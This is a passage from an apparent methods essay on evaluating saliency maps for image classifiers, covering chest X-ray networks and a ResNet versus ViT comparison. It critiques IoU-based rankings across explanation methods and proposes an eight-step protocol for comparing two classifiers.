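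Even the reversal depends on how one averages across classes. Elangovan and Ting give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for 4% of the test images but 53% of the score. Within individual classes, DenseNet201 is ahead under both methods for normal scans and COVID-19, and InceptionV3 is ahead under both for tuberculosis and lung opacity. The order changes only for pneumonia. The overall reversal comes mostly from changes in the size of the leads, such as DenseNet201's lead on normal scans, which rises from 0.027 to 0.194.

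The choice of score matters at least as much. Elangovan and Ting also measured the correlation between each network's earlier and later maps, and under both methods the three networks rank in the opposite order by correlation than by IoU. ResNet50V2, which they call a universal failure, has the highest correlations. The size of the salient regions might explain this. The threshold for these regions was only 0.2, which could make them large, and two random regions that each cover 87% of an image have an IoU of about 0.77. InceptionV3's high IoU under LayerCAM could therefore partly reflect large regions, but the paper doesn't report their area.

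These problems weaken the ranking of the three networks but not the main argument. Elangovan and Ting argue against relying on one well-chosen method because there is no accepted way to match methods to architectures. They also imagine a hospital that approves a network based on LayerCAM and then shows its doctors Grad-CAM++ maps. The evidence about the network's explanations would no longer apply, even though the network hasn't changed.

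They want conferences to require at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulators to require makers of medical AI to name the method they used, which both seem reasonable. Their proposal that benchmarks penalize models whose scores vary between methods needs more care. In the invented example without an interaction, both models have a variance of 0.0225 across the two methods, although the gap between them is the same under both. The penalty would treat a method effect that all models share as a weakness of each model. It would be better to measure how much the gap between models changes when the method changes.

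### When methods agree for the wrong reason

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a flaw. Wróbel and colleagues saw patch-grid artifacts in maps from SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and several methods made for transformers. A transformer could get a low score under all of these methods because of these artifacts.

Some methods are so similar that they hardly count as separate evidence. Cedro and Chlebus used Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, both of which multiply gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. Across eleven models and three datasets, the average scores from these two methods never differed by more than 0.004. A majority vote among five methods that included both would count nearly the same evidence twice.

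Their results also show that requiring the methods to agree can leave the best model undecided. On the photographs of cats and dogs, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet came first under all five methods, though its lead was only 0.001 under two of them. On X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the five methods ranked three different models first. The broader finding that larger models don't consistently score higher is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on any single pair of models.

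A disagreement between methods doesn't prove that two models are equally aligned. If one of the methods works badly on transformers, its result isn't a good reason to reject the result of a method that works well. The comparison is then unresolved until someone finds a better second method.

Averaging the maps from several methods mixes different quantities and can misrepresent each of them. In the earlier investment example, the capital was more sensitive to the second investment, but the first contributed more. If we rescale each pair of values so that the larger is 1, the sensitivities become 0.105 and 1, and the contributions become 1 and 0.095. Averaging sensitivity and contribution then gives about 0.55 for each investment, so the combined map rates them as equally important, which is wrong on both measures.

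Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report every map together with its assumptions, but an average like this has no clear assumptions of its own. Elangovan and Ting also object that if a network looks stable under one method and unstable under another, a hospital can't tell from a combined score which result to act on. It seems better to keep the maps separate and compare the conclusions.

### A protocol for comparing two classifiers

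Researchers can follow both recommendations by using one method within each comparison, then repeating the whole comparison with another method. For example, they could do this for a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 that both classify dogs.

1. Choose the method and all its settings before looking at any scores. For Integrated Gradients, the settings include the baseline. For Grad-CAM on a transformer, they include the block, the place within it, the weighting and the treatment of the class token. This guards against picking the version that flatters a favourite model, and it lets others reproduce the maps.

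2. Choose the layer by a rule that makes sense for both networks. One option is the last layer with a spatial grid whose cells can still affect the logit. Repeating the comparison at a neighbouring layer reveals whether the ranking depends on this choice. Picking the layer with the highest alignment score would defeat the purpose.

3. Explain the same class in both networks. If each map explains the network's own top guess, one may be for "terrier" and the other for "poodle". Using the labelled class and only images that both networks classify correctly avoids this, though the result then applies only to those images, which are probably the easier ones. The target should be the logit in both cases, because a probability can also rise when the logit of a rival class falls.

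4. Bring the maps to the same resolution. The ResNet's Grad-CAM cells are 32 pixels wide and the transformer's patches are 16, so averaging both maps over 32-pixel cells is a fair compromise. This keeps fine speckle, or a large block of tied values, from deciding the result.

5. Use the same annotations and keep as many pixels as each annotation contains, as Cedro and Chlebus do. Neither model can then gain from a larger salient region. If r is the share of these pixels that lies inside the annotation, IoU is simply r/(2 − r), so both scores rank any single image's maps in the same order. An outline is better than a box if the question is whether the model relies on the dog or on the grass around it.

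6. Report the salient area and the score that a random map would get. On Cedro and Chlebus's X-rays of collapsed lungs, the annotations cover 1.4% of the average image, and the best Vanilla Gradients score is 0.033. That looks hopeless next to ResNet-18's Grad-CAM score of 0.368 on cats and dogs. But it is more than twice the chance level, while 0.368 is only about a quarter above it. An untrained copy of each network makes a useful second baseline, since it can reveal patterns that come from the architecture alone.

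7. Repeat everything with a second method that rests on a different principle and doesn't share the known flaws of the first. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ would be a poor pair. A method that hides patches and records the change in the logit would complement Grad-CAM better. For each method, compute the gap between the models image by image, with a confidence interval. If both intervals lie on the same side of zero, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice between these two methods. If they lie on opposite sides, the interaction is the finding. If either includes zero, the question is still open.

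8. Change the image and see what the models do. Putting the same dogs on a beach tests directly whether a model needs the lawn, and it guards against an error that both saliency methods share. If both methods suggest that the transformer relies more on the dog, but its accuracy falls further than the ResNet's on the beach, the maps have failed to predict the behaviour that mattered.

A claim about architectures also requires training several copies of each network. Bang and colleagues' three smile classifiers had very different maps despite learning from the same balanced data. With only one copy of each network, researchers could easily mistake a difference this large for one between a ResNet and a transformer.
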